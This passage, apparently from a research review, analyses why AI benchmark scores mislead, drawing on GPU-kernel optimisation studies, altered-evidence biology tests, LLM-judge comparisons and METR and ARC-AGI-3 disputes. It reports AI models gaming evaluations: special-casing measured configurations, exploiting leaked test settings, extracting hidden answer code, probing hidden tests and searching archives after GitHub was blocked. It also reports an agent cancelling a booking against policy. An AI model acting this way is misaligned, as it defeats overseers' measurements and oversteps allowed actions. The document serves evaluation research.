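Scoring one useless candidate checks for only one way of skipping the task. KernelBench's ReLU test would catch a kernel that outputs only zeros, but not the one that copies its input. A designer can try several useless candidates, but low scores for all of them don't rule out an exploit that nobody has thought of.

### Use a held-out test

A held-out test shows whether a gain carries over to conditions the loop never scored. A lower score on that test doesn't by itself show which problem caused it. If a few measured items were faulty, repairing or removing them should make the difference disappear. If the evaluator left out conditions that matter, the measured gain will be real and repeatable but won't carry over.

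Gallego investigated the cause of every such failure in two suites of kernel tasks for Apple's graphics processors. Metal-Sci has ten tasks from scientific computing, such as simulating heat flow and gravity, and Metal-ZK has 12 from cryptography. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each wrote kernels in a loop of 10 to 15 rounds that tried one new version per round and kept the best so far. No prompt asked a model to game the test.

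Each task had three measured configurations and one held-out configuration that Gallego tested only after the search. A configuration fixed settings such as problem size. The score was the geometric mean of the kernel's speeds in the three measured configurations, each as a fraction of the fastest speed the hardware allows. Any wrong output made the score zero.

Sixty-five searches finished, 30 in Metal-Sci and 35 in Metal-ZK. In 53 of them, the final kernel was at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting kernel in the measured configurations. Of these wins, 16 (30%) failed to transfer, meaning the held-out speed-up was below 1.05 or the output was wrong. Metal-Sci had seven failures in 21 wins, and Metal-ZK had nine in 32.

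| Cause of the failure | Number | Example | Measured speed-up | Held-out speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning for the measured configurations | 9 | Opus 4.7 on sumcheck | 8.14× | 0.90× |
| Incorrect code that the measured configurations never ran | 2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro on a table-lookup proof | 36.5× | Wrong output |
| Strategy that suited only the measured data or sizes | 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro on sorting points into buckets | 6.87× | 1.02× |
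| Harmless hardware limit | 2 | Opus 4.7 on a wave simulation | 1.26× | 1.00× |

Only the first three causes point to an evaluation-boundary problem. In the wave simulation, the starting kernel already ran at 97% of the hardware's limit in the held-out configuration, so even a genuine improvement could barely have increased its speed there.

The lookup-proof kernel had a separate branch for the held-out type of arithmetic, with one constant wrong by five units in about nine billion. The loop never ran that branch, so the error had no effect during the search. GPT-5.5 wrote the same branch with the correct constant, and its kernel was 46.0 times as fast in the measured configurations and 27.2 times as fast in the held-out one.

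In the bucket task, points were spread evenly across buckets in the measured data, but about 38% of them fell into one bucket in the held-out data. Gemini's kernel gave each bucket a single worker, so most of the workers had to wait for the busiest one. Opus 4.7 used a different method that also relied on an even spread, and its speed-up fell from 8.36× to 1.18×. This still counts as a successful transfer because it is above the 1.05× threshold, even though most of the gain was lost. The 30% failure rate would have been higher if Gallego had required kernels to keep, say, half of their measured gain.

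### The sumcheck kernel

Sumcheck is a procedure in cryptographic proofs that lets somebody verify a very large sum without adding up every term. In one round, the kernel receives d tables of numbers and splits the entries of each table into pairs. It treats each pair as two points on a straight line, multiplies the lines from the different tables together, and adds up the results:

h(t) = Σⱼ Πᵢ [uᵢⱼ + t(vᵢⱼ − uᵢⱼ)], for t = 0, 1, …, d

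Here uᵢⱼ and vᵢⱼ are the two numbers in pair j of table i. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime.

With two tables, the formula needs only three multiplications for each pair. If the first table's pair is a₀ and a₁ and the second table's is b₀ and b₁, the products are a₀b₀, a₁b₁ and (2a₁ − a₀)(2b₁ − b₀). All three measured configurations had two tables. In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 added a branch that computed these three products when there were two tables (d = 2), which it called "the benchmark case". For any other d, the kernel used a slower general loop.

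The final kernel ran 8.14 times as fast as the starting kernel in the measured configurations, but 0.90 times as fast in the held-out configuration, which had three tables and a different prime. Its output was correct in both cases. The task description required a kernel that works for any d, so the measured score covered only part of the target. A user who needs only two tables and the measured prime would still get the speedup.

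GPT-5.5's kernel for the same task was 10.1 times as fast in the measured configurations and 4.28 times as fast in the held-out one, so it was possible to speed up the held-out configuration. But the held-out test changed both the number of tables and the prime, so it couldn't show which had caused the slowdown in Opus's kernel. When Gallego repeated Opus's search, the new kernel had no branch for two tables, yet it was 5.3 times as fast on the measured configurations and again slower on the held-out one (0.89×). It had sped up multiplication only for the measured prime. The original branch may therefore not fully explain the original slowdown.

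This repeat was one of only three. The other searches ran once per combination of task and model, all on Apple M1 Pro chips. Gallego is the paper's only author. If the 53 wins were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 20% to 44%, but the real uncertainty is greater because several wins come from the same task. The experiments are good evidence that such failures arise without anyone asking for them, but they can't show how common they are in other loops.

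### How passing a held-out test can mislead

Three of the 12 Metal-ZK task descriptions accidentally disclosed the held-out configuration. One of these tasks was a step in Kyber, a standard encryption method, that uses arithmetic which wraps around at a number called the modulus. The description said the modulus would be 3329 or 8380417. The loop measured only 3329, and 8380417 was held out. GPT-5.5 wrote a separate fast version for each modulus. Its kernel was 3.92 times as fast in the measured configurations and 4.08 times as fast in the held-out one. The held-out speedup isn't evidence of transfer, even though it is larger, because the model knew the held-out modulus and had written code for it.

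Across the three tasks, four winning kernels had a special branch for the disclosed configuration, and all four count as successful transfers. Counting them as failures would raise the failure rate from 30% to 38%. Excluding only the two harmless hardware limits from the failures would lower it from 30% to 26%.

Gallego then ran a redaction experiment in which each model attempted each of the three tasks once with the disclosure and once without it. With the disclosure, four of the nine final kernels had a special branch for the held-out configuration. Without it, all four branches disappeared. GPT-5.5 added one new branch for a digest width (the length of a hash function's output) that a published signature standard uses, but it optimised every width equally and the kernel transferred well.

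Removing the disclosure did not lower the overall pass rate, which was seven out of nine with it and eight out of nine without. All the kernels for the other two tasks passed either way. The results for Kyber were mixed:

| Model | Held-out speed-up with disclosure | Held-out speed-up without disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Wrong output | 2.29× |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54× | 2.17× |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.31× | 0.68× |

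Gallego emphasises the fall in GPT-5.5's result and concludes that the disclosure had hidden a failure to generalise. But the other two models did better without it, and each figure comes from a single search. The experiment is fairly strong evidence that disclosure led models to write special branches, but much weaker evidence about how it affected transfer.

### Six rules for designing held-out tests

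Gallego draws six rules from these experiments:

1. **Check task descriptions for leaks.** At least one model exploited each of the three disclosures.
2. **Assume that models can guess values from a short public list.** Unusual data, or a setting that puts the same code under heavier load, is harder to anticipate. If the held-out test varies the problem size, the size should be an unusual one. Grids 192 and 1,536 cells wide exposed two GPT-5.5 kernels tuned for powers of two.
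3. **Don't rely on instructions to prevent gaming.** The sumcheck description said that kernels must not have configuration values built in. Opus's kernel complied by reading d while it ran, and then branched on it.
4. **Know what each detection method misses.** A text search for branches that test configuration values is cheap and catches the explicit cases, but a kernel can favour the measured configurations without such a branch.
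5. **Test held-out speed as well as correctness.** All nine kernels tuned for the measured configurations gave correct held-out output, but eight ran slower than the starting kernel.
6. **Report the cause of each failure.** A failure rate alone can't distinguish gaming from a hardware limit.

The evidence does not fully support the third rule. The sumcheck case shows that a model can get round an instruction, but Gallego did not compare searches with and without such instructions, so we cannot conclude that they never help. The second rule works best against kernels that list particular values, as his bounds also imply. It protects less against strategies such as Gemini's bucket sorting, which contained no branch for any configuration.

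### Change the evidence

Another test is to change the data so that the right answer changes, and check whether the candidate's answer changes too. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) applied this test to AI agents that answer biology questions by analysing data files. If the answer key has local errors, answers recalculated from the data will contradict it on particular questions. An evaluator that doesn't check whether answers come from the data will reward answers that don't, even if the key is entirely correct.

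Zhang and Li found both problems in BAISBench, a benchmark about gene activity in individual cells. They identified 22 questions that a simple calculation on the supplied data could settle. For four of these, the data did not support the official answer, and in one case a gene that the question depended on was missing from the files. These four are scoring anomalies, and Zhang and Li excluded them. For each of the other 18, they made three altered versions of the data. One had only harmless changes, such as reordering the cells. Another removed the evidence for the official answer, and the last reversed the evidence so that it supported a different option.

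One question was which gene scientists had used to identify endothelial cells, which line blood vessels, in a human tendon. The answer was PECAM1, and all 16 runs got it right with the original data. After Zhang and Li deleted PECAM1 from the data, all 16 runs still chose it. In one of them, the agent noted that the gene was missing and called it "the only option left". Zhang and Li then swapped the values for PECAM1 and another option, PAX7, so that the data pointed to PAX7. The benchmark gave full marks to the 11 runs that stayed with PECAM1 and no credit to the five that switched to PAX7.

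Across the 18 questions, agents running three Claude models were 95% accurate with the data and 83% accurate without it. They followed the reversed evidence in 61% of runs. In only 41% of runs, the agents gave the correct original answer, reacted when the evidence was removed and also followed the reversal. The harmless changes altered answers no more often than repeating a run did, so chance doesn't explain these results.

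Zhang and Li also measured whether evaluators reward agents for following the data. Their flip AUC is the probability that an evaluator gives a randomly chosen run that followed the reversed evidence a higher score than a randomly chosen run that did not, with a tie counting as half. An evaluator that always rewards following the evidence gets 1, and one that takes no account of it gets about 0.5. The benchmark score got 0.11, so it favoured the run that did not follow the evidence nearly nine times in ten. An LLM judge that read a condensed record of each agent's analysis did about as badly, at 0.12.

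The experiment's design partly explains these low figures. Both evaluators still used the original answer key, and the judge was not told that the data might have changed. A score based on matching the key necessarily penalises an answer that departs from it. The judge's result is more informative because the judge had access to the analysis and could have given credit for it. When Zhang and Li told the judge that matching the key was not enough, its flip AUC rose to 0.83.

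An agent that keeps its answer after the evidence is reversed may have considered the data and distrusted it, as a scientist might reasonably distrust a file that contradicts well-established biology. But most runs that kept the original answer didn't mention a conflict, and agents were only slightly more likely to follow a reversal that looked biologically ordinary (67%). Deleting evidence is a weaker test than reversing it because an agent can still reach the official answer by using the remaining data to rule out the other options.

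Prior knowledge seems to be an important cause. Zhang and Li replaced all gene names with meaningless codes for the ten questions about particular genes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with data barely changed. The share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%.

Altering the data can leave traces that reveal the test. During development, one agent discovered a swap from a file name stored inside a compressed file. Zhang and Li then passed every version of the data, including the original, through the same software to remove such traces. They also had to build and check each version by hand, which limited the study to these 18 questions and four synthetic genetics problems.

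### Compare evaluators

Two evaluators that measure the same property should usually agree. If one has a local fault, their disagreements should involve identifiable items and disappear once the fault is fixed. If one leaves out something important, the disagreements should recur in the same direction across many items and candidates.

Im's main experiment used tau2-bench, in which an AI agent talks to a simulated customer and can change an airline's or a shop's database. The benchmark's own method, native scoring, compares the final database and the agent's actions with the correct ones. A company that runs such an agent usually has no record of the correct result, so it may have an LLM judge score the conversation instead. Im scored 2,160 conversations both ways.

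The judge passed 929 (92.3%) of the 1,007 conversations that native scoring failed, and failed only 17 that native scoring passed. Overall, the two agreed on just 56.2% of conversations. Random variation in the judge can't explain this, because when run twice it gave the same verdict on 98.2% of conversations.

In one conversation, a customer asked to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy did not allow the agent to cancel. The agent cancelled it anyway, and the conversation ended politely. Native scoring failed the agent because the final database was wrong, while the judge passed it based on the transcript.

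The disagreement shows that the two evaluators measure different things, but it doesn't show which is right. An agreement rate is symmetrical, so it would still be 56.2% if the judge were perfect and native scoring made all the errors. To find out which evaluator was right, Im and a colleague each labelled 120 conversations without seeing either evaluator's verdict, then settled their differences. Im used the labels to estimate results for the full set.

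| Result for whether the agent handled the request correctly | Native scoring | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the human verdict | 81.8% | 58.4% |
| Passed a conversation that people failed | 7.0% | 39.9% |
| Failed a conversation that people passed | 11.2% | 1.8% |

Native scoring was closer to human judgement, but the judge was right about some of the 929 conversations. Native scoring marked 46.6% of all conversations as failures, and people considered the handling correct in roughly a quarter of those (11.2% of all conversations).

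The judge did worst on changes that the agent should not have made. Human labellers confirmed 11 such conversations in the sample, and the judge passed all of them, even with the policy document in its prompt. A simple rule caught all 11 by checking whether the task called for a database change and whether one had happened. A stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of the 11 when it read the complete transcripts. With the policy document added, it passed none, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that people considered fully correct.

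The human labels are also an imperfect reference. Im, the paper's only author, was one of the two annotators, and the other works for the same organisation. Even after discussing their criteria, the two agreed in only 74% of conversations on whether the agent had followed policy.

Agreement between evaluators can mislead too. In Zhang and Li's study, scores from a second judge, made by a different company, had a correlation of 0.91 with the first judge's. The second judge's flip AUC was 0.10, so both judges were making the same mistake. Evaluators can also disagree without either being wrong. *EvalResearchBench* lists six models that average 0.75% on ProgramBench and 87.6% on SWE-bench Multilingual. Models rebuild whole programs from scratch on ProgramBench and fix bugs on SWE-bench Multilingual, so a large difference in scores doesn't indicate a fault in either benchmark.

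### Audit the mechanism

A mechanism audit tries to establish what produced a candidate's score. With a scoring anomaly, it should find a fault in a test item, the harness or a setting. With an evaluation-boundary problem, it should find the part of the candidate that benefits from what the evaluator leaves out.

Gallego had an AI model, Claude Fable 5, read the full record of each search that failed to transfer, including the prompts, the results and every version of the kernel. The model had to support each diagnosis with a specific piece of code, or with measurements if the cause was a hardware limit. Gallego reviewed all the diagnoses. A second AI auditor then examined the same 16 failures and five other kernels without seeing the first diagnoses. The two auditors chose the same category in 15 of the 21 cases and agreed in 18 on whether the cause was gaming or harmless.

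The two auditors disagreed about two Opus kernels for physics simulations. The first thought Opus had adopted a strategy that worked best on small grids, while the second attributed the small slowdowns on larger grids to noise. If the second auditor was right, the breakdown of the 16 failures would include one overfitted strategy and four harmless cases, instead of three and two.

An audit can find problems that a search for suspicious code would miss. One Metal-ZK task was a special kind of multiplication on 128-bit numbers. Opus 4.7 sped up a shared routine by giving each thread (one of the graphics processor's parallel workers) a small lookup table. The measured configurations used three copies of the routine in each thread, and the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as the starting kernel. The held-out configuration used 15 copies, which no longer fitted in the chip's fastest memory, and the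 kernel ran only 0.34 times as fast. The code had no branch for the measured configurations, and there was no mention of the held-out one in the model's reasoning over ten rounds.

Suspicious-looking code can also be harmless. In another task, Opus wrote a separate branch for each of the three sizes listed in the description and optimised them equally. The held-out size was one of the three, and the kernel was still slightly faster there (1.06×). Gallego therefore treats a branch as gaming only if the measured part is well optimised and the rest is slow, wrong or written for a disclosed test.

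A convincing explanation may still be incomplete. The repeated sumcheck search produced a similar slowdown without the suspicious branch. An investigator can test an explanation by removing the suspected code, or improving the neglected part, and scoring the kernel again. The agent's own account is less reliable evidence, since an agent can notice that a gene is missing from the data and still give it as the answer.

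| Test | Scoring anomaly | Evaluation-boundary problem | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure again | The score changes if chance or a temporary fault caused it | The score stays about the same | Wrong answer keys also give repeatable scores |
| Repair and rescore | The affected scores change and the intended claim holds again | Misleading scores remain or return | Stored candidates don't show what a new search would find |
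| Submit a useless candidate | It does well on a few faulty items | It does well on most items | It tests only one way of doing nothing |
| Use a held-out test | The gap disappears after faulty items are repaired | A real measured gain fails to carry over | Leaks can hide a problem, and hardware limits can imitate one |
| Change the evidence | The original data contradict the key on particular items | Answers that ignore the change still get credit | A candidate may have good reason to distrust the altered data |
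| Compare evaluators | Disagreements involve identifiable items and end after a repair | Disagreements keep recurring in one direction | Evaluators can share an error or have different legitimate targets |
| Audit the mechanism | The fault lies in an item, the harness or a setting | The candidate benefits from something the evaluator leaves out | A plausible explanation may not be the real or only cause |

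## Cases where the classification is disputed

Suppose an optimisation loop searches for the fastest program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n. The designers expect programs to share the additions among a processor's eight cores, and their instructions require it. One candidate violates the instruction by calculating n(n + 1)/2 on a single core, which gives the right total for any n. Another uses all eight cores as instructed, but only to read from a table of correct totals for the 20 values of n that the evaluator tests. Both finish almost instantly and get the same score, but only the first works for other values of n.

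The designers foresaw neither method, so we can't distinguish the two programs by whether their methods were expected. An unexpected method is still a sensible reason to inspect a run. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), suggests having AI reviewers flag every successful solution that differs from the expected one, then having people check the flags. Without the human check, an evaluator would throw out good ideas. A speed-of-light bound like the one Hari and colleagues used would also reject the formula if the bound assumed that a program must do all the additions.

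Classifying these programs by whether they broke the rules gives the wrong answer, because the useful program broke the instruction and the useless one followed it. The designers wanted a fast sum, and the instruction only described a way to get one. If they had wanted to study how well programs share work among cores, the formula would have been useless to them and breaking the instruction would have mattered.

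Whether intent matters is a harder question, because people usually reserve the word "cheating" for someone who knows better. But a score can be just as misleading when nobody meant to deceive. In the CacheCraft searches, a mutation inflated the score by removing one step from a program, without any plan to do so. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut, and does not treat the label as proof of deceptive intent. When the institute questioned models about such actions, the models called the actions wrong less than half the time. Some described them as allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the task. An investigator who had to establish intent first would often be unable to classify the score.

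CAISI's *Background* holds that a measurement's validity depends on the evaluator's intent, not the model's. It treats a model's willingness to defy the spirit of its instructions as a separate question, which matters to anyone deciding whether to trust the model with real work. AISI found cases in which a model considered whether an action would be cheating, then took the action anyway. This is evidence about how the model may behave elsewhere, but the score would be just as wrong if the model had acted innocently.

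"The evaluator's intent" could mean the method the designers had in mind, in which case using the formula would be cheating. Hamin and Edelman of CAISI avoid this ambiguity by defining evaluation cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it is implemented, in a way that undermines the measurement. Under this definition, using the formula is not cheating if the target is a fast, correct sum.

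The two programs differ in whether the method would still deliver the target in the conditions the score is supposed to represent. Testing a few new values of n would show this. Luo and colleagues' 1101× kernel, which skips the scoring only when doing so makes no difference, is a real example of a legitimate shortcut. This criterion works only if people agree on the target. In several recent disputes, either they did not agree or the evidence could not show whether a model had met the target.

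### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which it tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains that this is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. A horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean that the model can run for 11 hours.

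The estimate comes from fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. In its basic form, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half.

METR counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task disallows. Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In others, it used intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon under three ways of scoring such runs:

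| Scoring of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model would not have solved the task legitimately |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs are representative of the discarded ones |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Not reported | Exploiting the task shows the same ability as solving it |

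METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for a user who would reject any result obtained by cheating, but it may understate what the model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to solve the task without it. Even so, 11.3 hours isn't a guaranteed minimum, because any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success and raises the figure.

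Discarding the runs seems more neutral, and CAISI suggests it as an option when violations are rare. It works if cheating is unrelated to difficulty. If Sol cheated mostly on tasks it couldn't otherwise solve, discarding those runs removes likely failures and raises the estimate. Discarding runs also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the upper end of the interval is nearly 900 times the lower end.

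The third choice is the hardest to defend as a measure of software ability. Finding the expected answer in hidden source code may take considerable skill, but when someone needs new software, there is no such answer to find.

A small change in the results for long tasks can greatly change the estimate. Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of attempts at one-hour tasks and 45% of attempts at 16-hour tasks. The curve through those two points gives a horizon of about 11 hours. If the second figure is 65% instead, the horizon is about 150 hours. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite are designed to take 16 hours or more, so reclassifying every attempt at one of them would change the success rate on those tasks by 20 percentage points.

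The confidence intervals don't include the uncertainty about how to treat cheating. The 71-hour and 11.3-hour estimates each lie outside the other's interval. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities, because the result depends so heavily on how it detects and scores cheating. It also believes that prompts and exact task wording affect how often models cheat, so different instructions might have produced three different figures.

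METR still concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. This evidence is reasonable for a broad judgement but less independent than METR's own measurements.

The published results don't show whether this was a scoring anomaly or an evaluation-boundary problem. METR could identify the affected runs, as with an anomaly, but rescoring them couldn't restore the intended claim, because a run in which the model copied an answer doesn't show whether it could have worked one out itself. METR would have to close the leaks and run those tasks again. If Sol then attempted them legitimately, the faults would have been limited to those leaks. If it kept finding new leaks, the problem would be that the suite doesn't protect its answers from a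 model that looks for them.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that models have to learn by playing. For each completed level, the score is roughly (h/a)², where h is the number of actions in a human baseline and a is the number the model used. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level. Later levels carry more weight, and credit for beating the baseline is capped.

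*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that Astra's best scores in September 2026 were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, on the same set of games. In the Standard harness, a model has to write anything it will need later in visible notes. The adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, these preserve its hidden reasoning between requests and use compaction, which condenses a long conversation instead of dropping the oldest parts.

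The two headline scores also come from different settings for reasoning effort, but matching the settings doesn't make the gap go away:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize's policy is to base each result on a single run, so small differences in the table may be noise. The difference between the harnesses is far too consistent to be noise. The "max" run also cost less with the adapter, at about $17,000 compared with $26,000.

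OpenAI had already argued for the adapter's settings in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. The model could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Retaining the reasoning and switching on compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products, so customers who want to know how the model will perform in those products have good reason to prefer the higher figure.

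On this view, both of Astra's scores are valid. The Standard score shows how well the model plays with a minimal interface that is the same for everyone, and the adapter score shows how well it plays with the memory its developer intended it to have. ARC Prize accepts that the two harnesses measure different things, and has committed in its testing policy to reporting the results separately and labelling them.

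Neither setting contains any knowledge of the games. This distinguishes the adapter from the specially built harnesses that *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, excluded from its official leaderboard. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. In comments reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet likewise objects to harnesses built for the benchmark but accepts general settings that are open to all users of a model's API.

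Using adapter scores to compare models raises the same objection as testing models in different scaffolds, since each developer's adapter may be different. Chollet acknowledges "a potential parity issue" but finds it acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and cost.

Readers don't always learn which harness produced a score. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. A footnote discloses that Astra ran in OpenAI's harness, but the other two scores came from the standard one. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage repeated the comparison with Sol without this caveat. When both models use the standard harness, Astra's lead over Sol falls from 92 points to 55.

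A fair comparison with Opus 5 must also use the same reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% at high effort, the only level tested on these games. Astra scored 54.8% at that level in the Standard harness, so its lead was about 25 points, not the 70 that OpenAI's table suggests. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims that Opus 5 reached 99.95% in its own harness. That score is self-reported and deserves little weight, but if it is roughly right, Astra's 99.9% is no evidence that it leads Opus 5 under the most favourable conditions.

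The Standard harness doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so removing it may handicap them more than models trained differently. The 25-point lead is good evidence of how the two models compare in that interface, but weaker evidence of which would do better if each had the memory its developer provides.

The classification of the 36-point gap between Astra's two scores at maximum effort depends on what is being measured. If the target is performance in OpenAI's products, the Standard harness leaves out an important condition of use, which is an evaluation-boundary problem. If the target is a model's ability to decide for itself what to remember, the lower score is correct, because the adapter does part of the work being tested. Both harnesses may be sound, and the only error may be a claim that relies on the wrong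 one.

### Looking up an existing answer

CAISI divides evaluation cheating into two categories. Grader gaming is reward hacking during a test, for example when an agent disables a failing check instead of fixing the bug. Solution contamination is when the agent finds information that improperly reveals the answer, often by searching the internet. Solution contamination is more open to dispute because the copied solution may work perfectly.

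Contamination during a test, where an agent looks up the answers as it works, is different from contamination in training, where a model learned them before the test began. An agent can look up an answer published after its training ended, so using a recent model or a new question doesn't rule out contamination during the test. Cutting off internet access stops online searches but has no effect on answers the model has memorised.

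Successful cheating seems to have been uncommon in CAISI's own tests. Hamin and Edelman's lower bounds range from 0.1% to 4.8% of logs, depending on the benchmark and the kind of cheating. Even a low rate can distort comparisons, because only the models that find a loophole benefit from it.

The argument for allowing search is that competent professionals look things up. A programmer who rewrote a standard routine instead of looking it up would waste an employer's money. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) make this point in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, drawing on their work at Poolside, a company that develops coding models. They consider web search a vital ability for an agent and think blocking it would make a test less like actual use. In one example, an agent working on a graphics task found a small published program that solved a similar problem. The program offered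 inspiration but was not a direct copy of the answer, and they decline to call this cheating outright.

The argument against crediting an agent for finding a published fix is that many benchmarks reuse problems somebody has already solved. As CAISI points out, a programmer fixing a new bug can't look up how someone else will later fix it. An agent that finds the later fix during a test has shown that it can search, but not that it can repair a bug nobody has fixed yet.

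How much this matters depends on how often users' problems already have a published solution. Suppose an agent can solve half of all problems unaided and can find and copy a solution whenever one exists. If s is the share of problems with a published solution, its success rate is

s + 0.5(1 − s).

Both arguments about search can be right, because users differ in how often their problems already have solutions online. The agent scores 100% on a benchmark where every solution is online, but it would succeed only 55% of the time for a team whose problems are new 90% of the time. For a help desk where 80% of requests repeat known problems, it would succeed 90% of the time, and a test without internet access would understate that rate by 40 points.

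It also matters whether someone wants the solution or a measurement of the agent that produced it. A company that needs a faster kernel may be satisfied if its optimisation loop finds an existing one, provided the licence allows its use, but the same result would be poor evidence that the agent can invent kernels. Grader gaming is a problem for both purposes because it produces neither a working solution nor a meaningful score.

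Contamination can start as a fault in one test environment and turn out to be a wider problem. During training, one of Poolside's models suddenly reached about 64% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software repair, which would have put it first on the leaderboard. Its results on other benchmarks did not jump. As in the IQuest-Coder case, the test environment contained later versions of the code, including the fixes. Adams and colleagues removed these versions, but agents then looked for the fixes on GitHub, which hosts the original projects. When the team blocked GitHub, the agents searched web archives and other sites. Not all of these attempts succeeded, but Adams and colleagues concluded that better benchmark design alone can't solve the problem while agents have network access.

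### How much depends on stating the target beforehand

Some candidates fail under any target that a user could plausibly have had, so the user doesn't need to state the target in advance. Nobody who wants to add up numbers would accept a table of 20 stored answers, and a programmer who asks for a bug fix doesn't have to say that deleting the failed check is unacceptable.

Reasonable people disagree about search and memory settings because they want different things from the same test. Someone who decides what a score means after seeing it can choose the more flattering reading. Without a stated rule, evaluators can also run different tests under the same name. CAISI ran one coding benchmark with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify a preferred setting, so CAISI learned of the difference from the other evaluators' published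 transcripts.

CAISI advises evaluators to state all the rules they intend to enforce, and no others. One of its own prompts forbade agents to look up any additional information, although CAISI considered it reasonable for them to download and read the source code of the software under test, as human specialists often do. A rule that is too strict can hide real ability, just as the instruction to use eight cores would have disqualified the best way to add up the numbers. Evaluators therefore need to specify permitted methods only where the choice of method affects what the score is supposed to show.

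A stated rule also has to be enforced. When Adams and colleagues told agents not to use online solutions specific to the task, cheating fell but didn't stop. They still found the instruction useful, because they could then fairly penalise an agent that ignored it.

Even careful rules leave gaps. In March, *ARC-AGI-3* stated that its target was general intelligence, promised official scores without a harness and specified one prompt for every model. It did not settle whether memory features in a developer's API counted as part of the model, although it predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up behind the API, where an outside tester can't easily separate them from the model. Six months later, ARC Prize had to add a second category of results.

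A scoring rule can't make up for missing evidence. METR's standard method for scoring cheating gave Sol an estimated time horizon of 11.3 hours, but METR still had no legitimate attempts at some of the long tasks. In such a case, it is useful to ask which claims hold under every reasonable scoring choice. All of METR's estimates for Sol are compatible with a time horizon above five hours, although undetected cheating could weaken even that claim. Claude Mythos Preview had an earlier estimate of at least 16 hours. Sol appears to be behind it if cheating counts as failure and ahead if METR discards the cheating runs, so the results don't support a ranking of the two models.

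## When to stop treating a metric as evidence

Once evaluators know what caused an odd score, they still have to decide whether to keep using the metric. A metric stops being evidence for a claim when a high score is about equally likely whether the claim is true or false, or when nobody can estimate how likely it is in each case. Five observations can show or suggest that a metric has reached this point. They are drawn from the experiments and disputes described so far and are not an established standard.

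### Five criteria

An odd score that nobody can explain is the weakest reason to stop treating a metric as evidence. Until somebody finds the cause, the team can't tell which other candidates benefited from it. This uncertainty justifies holding back the score and the candidate, but not abandoning the metric, because odd scores are sometimes right, as the 1101× kernel speed-up seems to have been.

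A score that stays high after somebody removes the property it is meant to measure is much stronger evidence that the metric is misleading. If a forecasting program does equally well on scrambled data, its score can't show that it learned to forecast from the data. This result is enough on its own to reject that claim, provided that the property is really gone and the result holds on more than a few items. The metric may still be evidence of something else. Agents in the altered-evidence tests kept their answers after the supporting data had disappeared, but their scores could still indicate how much biology they knew.

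Gains on a metric may stop appearing in an independent measure because that measure is too noisy, too close to its maximum or aimed at something else. If a score rises by 5 points and the independent measure has a standard error of 4, the absence of a visible gain means little. On its own, a missing gain justifies only limiting the claim to the conditions that the team tested. It is stronger evidence against the metric if the independent measure could easily have detected a gain of the expected size.

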